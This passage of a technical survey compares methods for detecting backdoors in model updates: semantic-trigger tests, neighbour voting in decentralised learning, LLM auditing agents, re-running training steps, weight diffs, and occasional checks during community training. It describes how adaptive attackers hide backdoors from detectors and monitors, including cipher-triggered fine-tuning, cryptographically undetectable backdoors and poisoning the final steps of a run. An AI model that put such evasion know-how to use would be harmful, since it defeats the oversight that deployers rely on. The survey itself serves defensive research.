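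Detectors designed for small visible triggers did badly. K-Arm, which looks for a small patch that changes the model's answer, had a $J$ of 0.36 on one set of models and about zero on all the others in the main comparison. DFTND labelled every model in one of the two main datasets as clean. A detector that works well on patches may therefore fail on semantic triggers.

The researchers also tried an adaptive attacker, who trained the poisoned model to give the same scores as a clean one on ordinary images. They then tested the authority's method on 25 clean and 25 poisoned models, 15 of them from this attacker. $J$ fell to 0.48 with ordinary test images, but was 0.72 with images generated from the suspect model. The generated images have to activate a class strongly while differing from its usual examples. For a model that labels fruit as horses, the images generated for "horse" looked like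 fruit.

A $J$ of 0.72 corresponds to a detection rate between 72% and 100%, and a false rejection rate between 0% and 28%. The comparison is evidence for running two kinds of test, because the attacker had hidden the backdoor on ordinary images but had not fully hidden it on unusual ones. The study evaluated the two sets of images separately, so it does not show how well they would work together.

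Few owners could use this method on an update from a stranger, because it requires the full training data and recipe. It also costs about 100 times as much as training one model, though the authority can reuse its reference models as long as the task remains secret. The method suits an owner who outsources a training job and specifies every detail. Even then, a company that trained for less time than agreed to save money might fail the test without having planted a backdoor.

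### Repeated updates in decentralised learning

In decentralised training, an attacker may send an update every round, so the detection rate for one update is only part of the result. Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Your Neighbors Know* with a system called ARGUS. In their main experiments, 16 participants, two of them attackers, train an image classifier, and each exchanges models with three neighbours.

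When a participant receives an update, it searches for a small patch that makes the model give one particular answer. If the patch works often enough on the participant's own images, the participant asks the sender's other neighbours what they found. Their patches should be similar if the backdoor is real and unrelated if it is a false alarm, because false alarms usually come from the peculiarities of one participant's data. The participant rejects the update only if enough neighbours found a patch that resembles its own.

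The system sets the similarity threshold without any clean models. It simulates 10,000 pairs of random patches, measures how similar the patches in each pair are, and chooses a value that few pairs exceed. For the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the threshold was 0.42. Using simulated patches avoids the shortage of clean calibration models that affects most of the other methods, but it works only if false alarms produce random-looking patches, which they mostly did in the experiments.

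Asking the neighbours, as ARGUS does, greatly reduced false rejections. When each participant relied on its own search, it rejected 43.5% of all updates if everyone had similar data, and 82% if their data differed a lot. ARGUS reduced the 82% to 14%. A perfect detector would also have rejected about 14% if the two attackers were not neighbours, because about one in seven updates that honest participants receive would then come from an attacker.

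On CIFAR-10, ARGUS rejected 80.0% of malicious updates and 1.1% of honest ones per round. If each decision were independent and nobody excluded the attacker, at least one malicious update would get through in five rounds about 67% of the time. That would be a poor result for someone vetting adapters, but a miss matters less here because the receiver averages the update with other models and later honest training weakens the backdoor. Participants also stop accepting updates from anyone they repeatedly reject. Biswas and colleagues calculate that after 50 rounds, the chance that a participant has not permanently excluded a given attacker is below 0.01%, and the chance that it has excluded a given honest neighbour is at most about 0.02%.

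The final models are therefore the better measure. With moderately different data on CIFAR-10, the average ASR was 1.7% with ARGUS and 72.4% without a defence. With very different data, the rates were 6.9% and 78.0%. In the moderate case, accuracy on ordinary images was 53.3% with ARGUS and 54.7% with an ideal defence that knew who the attackers were. On two other datasets, the ASR with ARGUS was 0.0%.

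The attackers in these experiments knew the system, vouched for each other, and reported random patches to try to get honest participants rejected. But each main result comes from only three runs, and the usual trigger was a small square in the corner of the image. ARGUS does not cover semantic triggers, because its search can only produce patches. Detecting a backdoor like the mislabelled fruit would need a different local test.

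### Auditing agents

A language model can also investigate the update. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested this in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, for the case where a company lets customers fine-tune a model on their own data. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4, could read the customer's training data, query the model before and after fine-tuning, run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, and write code. It then gave the fine-tuned model a risk score from 0 to 10.

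Egler and colleagues tested eight kinds of malicious fine-tuning and five harmless fine-tuned models. The malicious kinds included a backdoor with a fixed trigger and an attack that taught the model to answer harmful requests only when the user wrote them in a cipher. A standard benchmark would have missed both. The auditor could learn the cipher from the training data, write a harmful request in it, and see that only the fine-tuned model answered.

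The auditor examined each model 20 times. With all its tools, it detected 56.2% of the malicious fine-tuning at a false rejection rate of 1%. The table shows how the detection rate depended on the auditor's access.

| What the auditor could use | Detection rate at 1% false rejections |
|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| The standard benchmark | 19.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% |
| Training data and questions to both models | 20.3% |
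| The same, plus a benchmark it could adapt to the suspected attack | 47.7% |
| All tools | 56.2% |

The first row is the closest to vetting an adapter from a stranger, because strangers usually send weights without the training data. Questioning both models is then almost useless unless the auditor guesses how to activate the hidden behaviour. An owner who requires contributors to submit their training data might therefore detect much more, although a dishonest contributor could submit different data from what they used. This can't happen in the setting Egler and colleagues studied, because the company does the training itself.

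The 56.2% detection rate depends on the score of a single harmless audit. There were 160 audits of malicious models and 100 of harmless ones, so a false rejection rate of 1% means one audit. The rates fit 90 malicious audits with a score of at least 9, of which only ten scored 10. If the company allows one false rejection, it can set the threshold at 9 and detect the malicious model in 56.2% of audits, but if it allows none, it must set the threshold at 10, and the rate falls to 6.2%.

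Combining several audits seems to help. Egler and colleagues also had another auditor read ten auditors' reports before giving a score. When the auditors could use only the training data and questions to the models, this method detected 49.4% with no false rejections, compared with 5.6% for a single auditor. Newer language models may do better than the 2025 model used in this study.

Some of the false alarms had a reasonable basis. Fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, and the auditor sometimes detected this. One harmless model had been trained on a language for which little training data exists, and it occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests. An owner might want to reject such an update too.

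### The rates together

The table lists these results alongside those from earlier tests. For the semantic backdoors, it gives the ranges of rates compatible with the reported $J$.

| Test | Attack | Tester's access | Detection rate | False rejection rate | Sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaFFLe, CIFAR-10 | Natural image feature in federated learning | Composed model, earlier models, clients' private data | 100% | 2.1% | 10 to 15 attacks, about 140 clean models |
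| Lelle | Phrase in a LoRA filter | Answers, and a list of phrases related to the trigger | 100%, or 83% without related phrases | Not measured | 30 poisoned adapters, 4 clean |
| CHORUS | Refusals in decentralised fine-tuning | Adapter, own adapter, private data, neighbours' results | 100% | 0.1–4.7% | 3 runs per setting, 1 attacker in each |
| Microsoft's scanner | Fixed phrase that produces a fixed message | Weights, kind of behaviour | 88% | 0% | 41 poisoned models, 13 clean |
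| Khilar | Fixed phrase in small language models | Weights, trusted base, clean fine-tuned models | 100% | 0% | 50 suspects from 4 trigger designs, 6 clean models |
| Hughes and colleagues | Several kinds of trigger in language models | Weights, behaviour, trigger's position, a list containing the trigger | Trigger ranked first in 50% | Not given | 28 combinations |
| Yan and colleagues, PICCOLO | Standard TrojAI backdoors | Weights, clean test data | 81% | 4% | 70 poisoned models, 70 clean |
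| Yan and colleagues, Llama 3.2 1B | Weak or strong poisoning | Weights, 100 models for training the detector | 17% weak, 7% strong | Not given | Not given |
| *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* | Semantic trigger in image models | Training data and recipe, own reference models | 86–100% | 0–14% | 14 poisoned models, 14 clean |
| *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* | The same, with 15 adaptive attacks | The same, with more reference models | 72–100% | 0–28% | 25 poisoned models, 25 clean |
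| Biswas and colleagues, ARGUS | Image patch in decentralised learning, adaptive | Update, private images, neighbours' results | 80% per update | 1.1% | 3 runs, 2 attackers in each |
| Egler and colleagues, all tools | Malicious fine-tuning of eight kinds | Training data, both models | 56.2% | 1% | 8 malicious models, 5 harmless, 20 audits each |
| Egler and colleagues, questions only | The same | Both models | 1.4% | 1% | The same |

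The highest detection rates come from testers who had a strong clue about the attack or good clean models for comparison. Lelle's tester had phrases much like the trigger, and CHORUS looks only for refusals. The best evidence that these advantages matter comes from comparisons within one study, because the attacks stay the same. Removing the related phrases lowered Lelle's rate from 100% to 83%, and removing the training data and most of the other tools lowered the auditor's rate from 56.2% to 1.4%.

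Detection rates also fall when the attack differs from the ones the method was built for. The meta classifier's rate on Llama 3.2 1B was 77% for standard poisoning, before the attacker changed the training intensity. Microsoft's scanner may have a similar limit. Hughes and colleagues point out that it assumes the trigger is one fixed phrase in front of the prompt, which excludes triggers that are scattered or change position.

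Multiplying the miss rates in two rows gives their combined miss rate only if the misses are independent. A clean suite that misses 90% of backdoors and a backdoor suite that misses 20% would together miss 18% if their misses were independent. But an attacker who chooses an unusual trigger and limits its side effects might escape both suites, and the combined miss rate could then be as high as 20%. To measure the combined rate, an owner would have to test both suites on the same poisoned updates.

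Three rows have no usable false rejection rate: Lelle's, the token look-up and the experiment with weak and strong poisoning. That experiment also has no sample size.

None of these studies gives both a detection rate and a false rejection rate for semantic triggers in a language model, for a language model assembled from several strangers' adapters, or for an adaptive attacker facing a hidden backdoor suite for a language model. An owner who needs those figures has to measure them by running the full procedure on planted backdoors and clean updates.

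## What a passed test leaves open and which other checks cover it

If a backdoor's trigger rarely or never appears in the test items, and the model behaves normally without it, the tests mainly measure how the model behaves when nobody is using the backdoor. Passing all of them is then weak evidence about how the model behaves when the trigger is present.

### How far off a tester must be

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, puts this argument into mathematical form. In a black-box evaluation, the tester sees only the model's answers. Srivastava compares a safe model with a backdoored one that gives the same answers except on triggered inputs. The tester runs $m$ tests, drawn at random from a fixed collection, and uses the answers to estimate how badly the model will do in real use. Whatever method the tester chooses, the estimate for at least one of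 the two models will be wrong on average by at least

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of test items that contain the trigger, and $\delta$ is the share of inputs in real use that contain it. $L$ is the difference between the model's average loss on triggered inputs and on other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last factor, $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, is the chance that none of the $m$ tests contains the trigger.

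For the prompt-injection filter, the loss is the error rate. Suppose an attacker sends 20% of incoming messages, all containing the trigger ($\delta = 0.2$), and the backdoor raises the error rate on those messages by 90 percentage points ($L = 0.9$). If the tester runs 1,000 tests and each test item has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing the trigger, the chance that none contains it is about 90%. The bound is then 0.041, or 4.1 percentage points.

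The real problem is larger than that. The backdoored filter's error rate in use is 18 points higher than the safe one's, and a tester who has seen no trigger cannot tell which filter it is. The best compromise is to guess halfway between the two, which is 9 points off either way. (Srivastava's proof gives away a factor of two, which is the main reason the bound is lower.)

Random sampling is a fair description of a clean suite. It fits a backdoor suite less well, because there the tester chooses the phrases and can follow up an odd answer. Srivastava therefore considers a tester who picks each input after seeing all the earlier answers. To make such clues worthless, the proof scatters the triggers at random, so that every new input has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of being one. After $m$ attempts, the tester has found a trigger with probability at most $m\varepsilon$, and the error is at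 least

$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon)$$

With the numbers from the example, this bound is only 0.002 percentage points. It is small because ordinary users would also hit a trigger only once in 10,000 messages, so there is little harm for the tester to misjudge. But someone who planted the backdoor would know the triggers and could send only those.

Srivastava covers that case with cryptography. A model could misbehave only when an input satisfies a hidden check that is practically impossible to satisfy without a secret key. The key's owner can turn every input into a trigger, so $\delta$ equals 1. A tester without the key can only guess, and each guess works with probability $2^{-n}$, where $n$ is the length of the hidden condition in bits. For $n = 128$, a billion guesses have a combined chance of success of about $3 \times 10^{-30}$.

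This result assumes that suitable cryptographic functions exist, which cryptographers widely believe but have not proved. It also assumes that the tester cannot run the hidden check separately from the model. Srivastava points out that a tester who could do so could easily make triggers. A team with the adapter's weights might conceivably extract the check, so the theorem fits a model behind an online service better than a downloaded adapter. All three results concern worst cases that Srivastava constructed for the proofs, and they do not imply that ordinary training produces such models.

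### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) shows that a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient tester who only queries the model could find even one input on which the backdoored and original versions differ. "Efficient" roughly means that the tester's computing time stays manageable as the problem grows. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, and most online commerce already depends on them.

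They also proved a version in which the tester can read all the weights and the training data and still cannot tell whether the model has a backdoor. This much narrower theorem covers a simple kind of learning called random Fourier features, not today's language models. It also assumes that a mathematical problem known as continuous learning with errors is hard to solve.

In that version, the dishonest trainer uses the agreed data and procedure but tampers with the random numbers the procedure needs. An owner who had supplied those numbers and repeated the training with the originals would get a different model from the trainer's. So checking how the trainer produced the model may reveal a backdoor that nobody can find by studying the finished model.

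### How well the premises hold up

Backdoors that researchers have planted in language models have mostly been easier to find than these theorems would suggest. Close variants of the trigger often activate the backdoor too, and testers may know what kinds of triggers attackers tend to use. Both raise $\varepsilon$, which lowers Srivastava's first bound.

Srivastava's assumption of normal behaviour is also strict, because it requires the safe and backdoored models to give identical answers on every input without the trigger. Training rarely achieves this and often leaves side effects like the ones BaFFLe's clients detected, though the single-pixel backdoors in *BadNets* had almost none. Such side effects help only a tester who has a clean model for comparison.

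If the tester can read the model's internal state, they can also use a probe to classify each input as triggered or not, a method Srivastava analyses. With a good enough probe, the tester can estimate the risk without searching for the trigger. But the method needs inputs from real use, including triggered ones, and the tester must know how accurate the probe is, so it is more suitable for monitoring a model in service than for deciding whether to accept an update. Srivastava's formula probably also underestimates the number of inputs needed, because it treats every input as informative about triggered behaviour, when only a few would be.

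The argument is therefore very strong against a clean suite alone, but it is strong against a backdoor suite only if the attacker has chosen an unusual trigger and trained the model to ignore anything similar. This is a realistic possibility, because an adaptive attacker would try to do both.

### Re-running a training step

An auditor can also check the training instead of looking for a trigger. The contributor declares the starting checkpoint, the data and the settings, and the auditor repeats part of the training to see whether it leads to the submitted weights. If the contributor secretly used poisoned data, the results should differ, whatever the trigger is.

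Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *Pots*, describe a way to do this one step at a time. After each step, the contributor sends the auditor the new weights and the recipe, which includes the batch of data, the optimiser settings and the random seeds. The auditor goes back to the previous checkpoint and repeats the step, but updates only the last layers, starting with the one that turns the model's internal state into scores for the next token. It then calculates the distance between its own last layers and the contributor's:

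$$\lVert W_{auditor} - W_{contributor} \rVert_2 < \epsilon$$

The auditor sets the threshold $\epsilon$ from the distances between honest runs and rejects the step if its distance exceeds $\epsilon$. Freezing the earlier layers saves time without distorting the comparison, because a single step calculates all its changes from the same starting weights. Over several steps, however, the frozen layers miss the updates made to the real ones, and the errors accumulate. In the experiments, the method became less sensitive when the auditor checked several steps together.

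Seddik and colleagues tested four language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. Poisoning 10% of a batch to make the model refuse legitimate requests gave an average attack success rate of 16% to 56%, depending on the model. At this level of poisoning, the distance rose markedly on most of the models even when only the last layer was checked. On Llama 3.2 1B, the increase appeared only when half the batch was poisoned, but checking a few more layers made the test more sensitive. If the contributor also ran three poisoned steps in secret, the distance more than tripled. Verification was up to three times as fast as training.

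These results are encouraging, but they are ratios of distances rather than detection rates, and they don't include false rejection rates. When vetting a LoRA adapter, the auditor may have nothing to compare in the last layer, because LoRA usually leaves it unchanged. The auditor also needs the same hardware as the contributor, because different processors produce slightly different weights from the same recipe.

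### Comparing gradients across different hardware

The hardware problem arises because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and two kinds of graphics processor may add in different orders. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measures how large these rounding differences are and rejects anything larger. It can check adapters as well as full sets of weights.

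The owner first publishes the starting model, the dataset and the full recipe. The contributor trains, saves a checkpoint every $s$ steps, and publishes a hash of all the checkpoints. Only then does the system choose at random which intervals to check, so the contributor can neither predict the choice nor replace a checkpoint afterwards. For each chosen interval, an audit committee does the following:

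1. It starts from the contributor's checkpoint at the beginning of the interval and repeats the training to the end.
2. It calculates the gradient twice on the same batch, once at its own endpoint and once at the contributor's.
3. It takes the difference for each parameter and sorts the differences by size.
4. It compares the sorted differences with a limit at a series of percentiles, and rejects the interval if any limit is exceeded.

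Using percentiles instead of one overall distance makes it harder to hide a change in a small group of parameters. If a contributor made large changes to 1% of them, the total distance might still look normal, but the largest differences would stand out. Su and colleagues set the limits by repeating honest training on ten types of processor, then multiplied them by three for safety. Before that increase, no configuration had a false rejection rate above 0.433%. The rate rose to 1.1% when they applied limits from a mathematics dataset to a different one, so new data may require recalibration.

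In tests on four models, the system detected every interval in which the contributor skipped a tenth of the data, reused old gradients, lowered the numerical precision or altered the inputs. In a harder test, an adaptive attacker who knew the limits applied the strongest manipulation that would still pass, aiming to flip 100 chosen predictions on which the model was nearly undecided. On Qwen3-4B, the attacker flipped 86% of them without the check and none with it, because any change small enough to pass was too weak to flip them. The main experiments did not include a backdoor with a trigger, so its effect on the gradients is still unmeasured.

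Su and colleagues also found evidence that clean suites can miss manipulation. They manipulated an image classifier to misclassify ten chosen images, and all ten manipulations worked. Its overall accuracy was 93.06%, compared with 93.14% after honest training.

Checking only some of the intervals saves the owner money but increases the chance of missing an attack. The table shows this trade-off for a run of a million steps with 500 intervals and a committee of five. The figures for extra computation and deposits come from Su and colleagues, and the last column follows from the random choice of intervals.

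| Intervals checked | Extra computation | Contributor's deposit | Chance of checking at least one of 10 tampered intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.1% | $2,436 | 10% |
| 5% | 14.3% | $493 | 40% |
| 10% | 28.4% | $256 | 65% |
| 15% | 42.4% | $181 | 81% |

The contributor loses the deposit if any checked interval fails. This should deter someone trying to save on computing costs, since the saving is limited, but it is less likely to deter someone planting a backdoor, which could be worth far more. If an attacker tampers with one interval and the owner checks 5% of them, the chance of detection is 5%. If the backdoor is worth $1 million to the attacker, the formula used by Su and colleagues would require a deposit of about $21 million. An owner who fears a determined attacker should check many more intervals, or all of them.

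### Recording evidence while training runs

The previous two methods need an auditor with enough computing power to repeat the work. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) have the contributor's own machines do most of this work. A program records every training step as it happens, including hashes of the data and the optimiser's state and a fingerprint of the weights before and after. Each record depends on the previous one, so nobody can later remove or edit a step without detection. The program also immediately repeats about 1% of the steps, chosen at random. The owner receives a certificate that ordinary processors can check.

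Recording all the weights at every step would take too long, so the program multiplies each weight matrix $\theta$ by a fixed matrix $Q$ with fewer columns and hashes the result, $\theta Q$, to make a fingerprint. Each number in $\theta Q$ mixes many weights, so someone trying to change the model without changing the fingerprint would have to adjust many weights at once, which would make the change easier to detect when the program repeats a step. Liu and Sharma tried to train a 100-million-parameter model to change its behaviour while keeping the fingerprint the same, and the check still caught every meaningful change.

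On a model with 2 billion parameters, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. With 1% of steps repeated, the system almost always caught swapped, added and removed training sequences when there were enough of them, according to earlier research, to poison a model. Such tampering affects many steps, which makes it likely that the system repeats at least one of them. The chance is 95% if 299 steps are invalid, but 1% if only one is. Liu and Sharma changed the training sequences in their tests but did not train an actual backdoor.

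The contributor doesn't have to show anyone the private data, which could make this the most acceptable method for organisations that cannot share it. But the owner has to trust the recording program, which runs on a machine the contributor controls. The practical version protects the program by scrambling its code, and Liu and Sharma simply assume that the contributor cannot alter or imitate it. Their security proofs rely on stronger cryptographic protection, which would be slower.

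### When the declared data is poisoned

All three methods check whether the contributor did the training they declared, but not whether that training was safe. If the dataset contains poisoned examples and the contributor declares it truthfully, repeating the training will produce the same backdoor, and the update will pass. For example, repeating the training of one of Lelle's backdoored adapters would only have confirmed that it came from the declared examples.

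Someone therefore has to examine the data as well. Repeating parts of the training makes this check more reliable, because it is then harder for a contributor to show the examiner a different dataset from the one used. If somebody discovers a poisoned document a year after release, the owner can use the certificate from Liu and Sharma's system to find out whether the model trained on it.

The safest arrangement is for the owner to supply the training data. This is impossible in federated learning, so the server has to rely on the hidden test suites, comparisons between clients, or limits on each client's influence.

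### Comparing the weights with the declared base

An attacker who can edit a model's file can add a backdoor without training. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* describes a backdoor called Lazarus that involves changing fewer than ten neurons. The altered model behaves normally in standard safety evaluations, but in one example a change of date made it run the attacker's code. Microsoft says it has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

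Microsoft recommends comparing every checkpoint with its declared base model before deployment and after each update. The comparison starts with a subtraction:

$$\Delta W = W_{checkpoint} - W_{base}$$

The tester then looks at how the changes are distributed. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights across the whole model, whereas an implanted neuron tends to appear as a large change in a few rows or columns. Suppose a layer has 4,000 neurons, and the update moved the weights of three of them by a distance of 0.9 and the rest by 0.01 to 0.03. The tester should find out why those three moved so much further.

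This check takes little work because nobody has to run the model or guess the trigger. The contributor has to declare only the base, but the owner needs an authentic copy of it. Microsoft's researchers found that advanced AI agents could spot suspicious weights when asked to look for them, but reliable detection required the original weights. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, warns that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". The report gives no detection or false rejection rates.

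The comparison will probably miss a backdoor added by ordinary fine-tuning, because those changes are spread out like those of a legitimate update. It also misses a backdoor already in the base, because the subtraction cancels it out. A submitted LoRA adapter already contains the difference, so the subtraction reveals nothing new about the adapter, though it can still show whether anyone has altered the base. An owner who has accepted several updates can add them to the base again and check that the result matches the composed checkpoint. A mismatch would reveal an edit made after testing, for example through a stolen account or a compromised storage system, which Microsoft names as possible routes for this attack.

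Microsoft also advises owners to limit the damage in case every check misses the backdoor. An agent should have only the permissions it needs and run its code in an isolated environment with restricted network access. A person should approve high-impact actions, such as running commands or changing permissions. These precautions would help against any trigger, but they are more useful for agents than for classifiers, because the prompt-injection filter does its harm as soon as it labels an attack BENIGN.

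### Occasional checks in a long training run

Honest training also helps protect a long run with many contributors. It tends to overwrite what a model learned earlier, so a backdoor can fade as other people's updates arrive. In *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026) combine this effect with occasional checks of the kind they had proposed the year before.

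In their system, the owner chooses one trainer at a time to carry out the next step. Let $p$ be the probability that this trainer is malicious, and $q = 1-p$ the probability that they are honest. An attacker needs $\tau$ malicious steps to plant a backdoor that works at least half the time. It keeps working through $\pi$ honest steps in a row and drops below that level at the next one. Any malicious step in between restores it fully. Once planted, the backdoor lasts on average for

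$$\mu_A = \frac{1-q^{\pi+1}}{p\,q^{\pi+1}}$$

steps. In an experiment with an image classifier, Seddik and colleagues fitted the values $\tau = 2$ and $\pi = 27$, so the backdoor was far quicker to plant than to remove.

These values show that fading alone is a weak defense. If 5% of steps are malicious, a planted backdoor lasts for about 64 steps. In the attacker's best case, one malicious step restores it, so the average wait is 20 steps and the backdoor works 76% of the time. In the attacker's worst case, every honest step wipes out partial progress, so the wait is 400 steps and the backdoor works 14% of the time. Either percentage is too high for an owner who plans to release the model. Some backdoors may not fade at all, and BadBone's becomes active only through later training.

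The owner therefore checks a random 10% of the steps. If each check catches a poisoned step with probability 0.9, the owner catches only 9% of poisoned steps. That would make little difference on its own, but each catch also cuts the trainer's weight in the random selection by a fifth, leaving about 11% of the original weight after ten catches. Malicious trainers get fewer and fewer turns, and eventually enough honest steps come between them for the backdoor to fade.

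Seddik and colleagues simulated 100 trainers, half of them malicious, over 10,000 steps. They averaged the results over ten runs:

| Set-up | ASR | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| One trainer, no checks | 99.8% | 79.7% |
| 100 trainers, no checks | 99.5% | 80.1% |
| 100 trainers, 10% of steps checked | 7.2% | 80.1% |

When half the trainers were malicious, honest updates alone barely changed the final attack success rate. Adding the checks lowered it to 7.2% and took about 3% more computing time. Accuracy was nearly the same for all three models, so the owner could not have used a clean suite to tell which was safest.

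The simulation assumes a detection rate of 0.9. Seddik and colleagues attribute this rate to their earlier method, but the study of that method reports distances between weights, not a detection rate. Their model also leaves out false rejections, which would gradually push honest trainers out of the selection too. The main experiment used one small image classifier and a patch as the trigger, so a backdoor could fade at a very different speed in a large language model.

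The defence also assumes that the attacker does not know when training will end. An attacker who knew could wait and poison the last few steps, leaving no time for honest updates to remove the backdoor. Two malicious steps were enough in the experiment. The owner therefore has to keep the schedule secret, which is difficult in an open project that has announced a target number of steps or tokens. Such an owner could run the final steps in-house. In the experiment, it took 28 honest steps to bring the ASR below 50%, so the owner would need to run considerably more and then test the checkpoint again.
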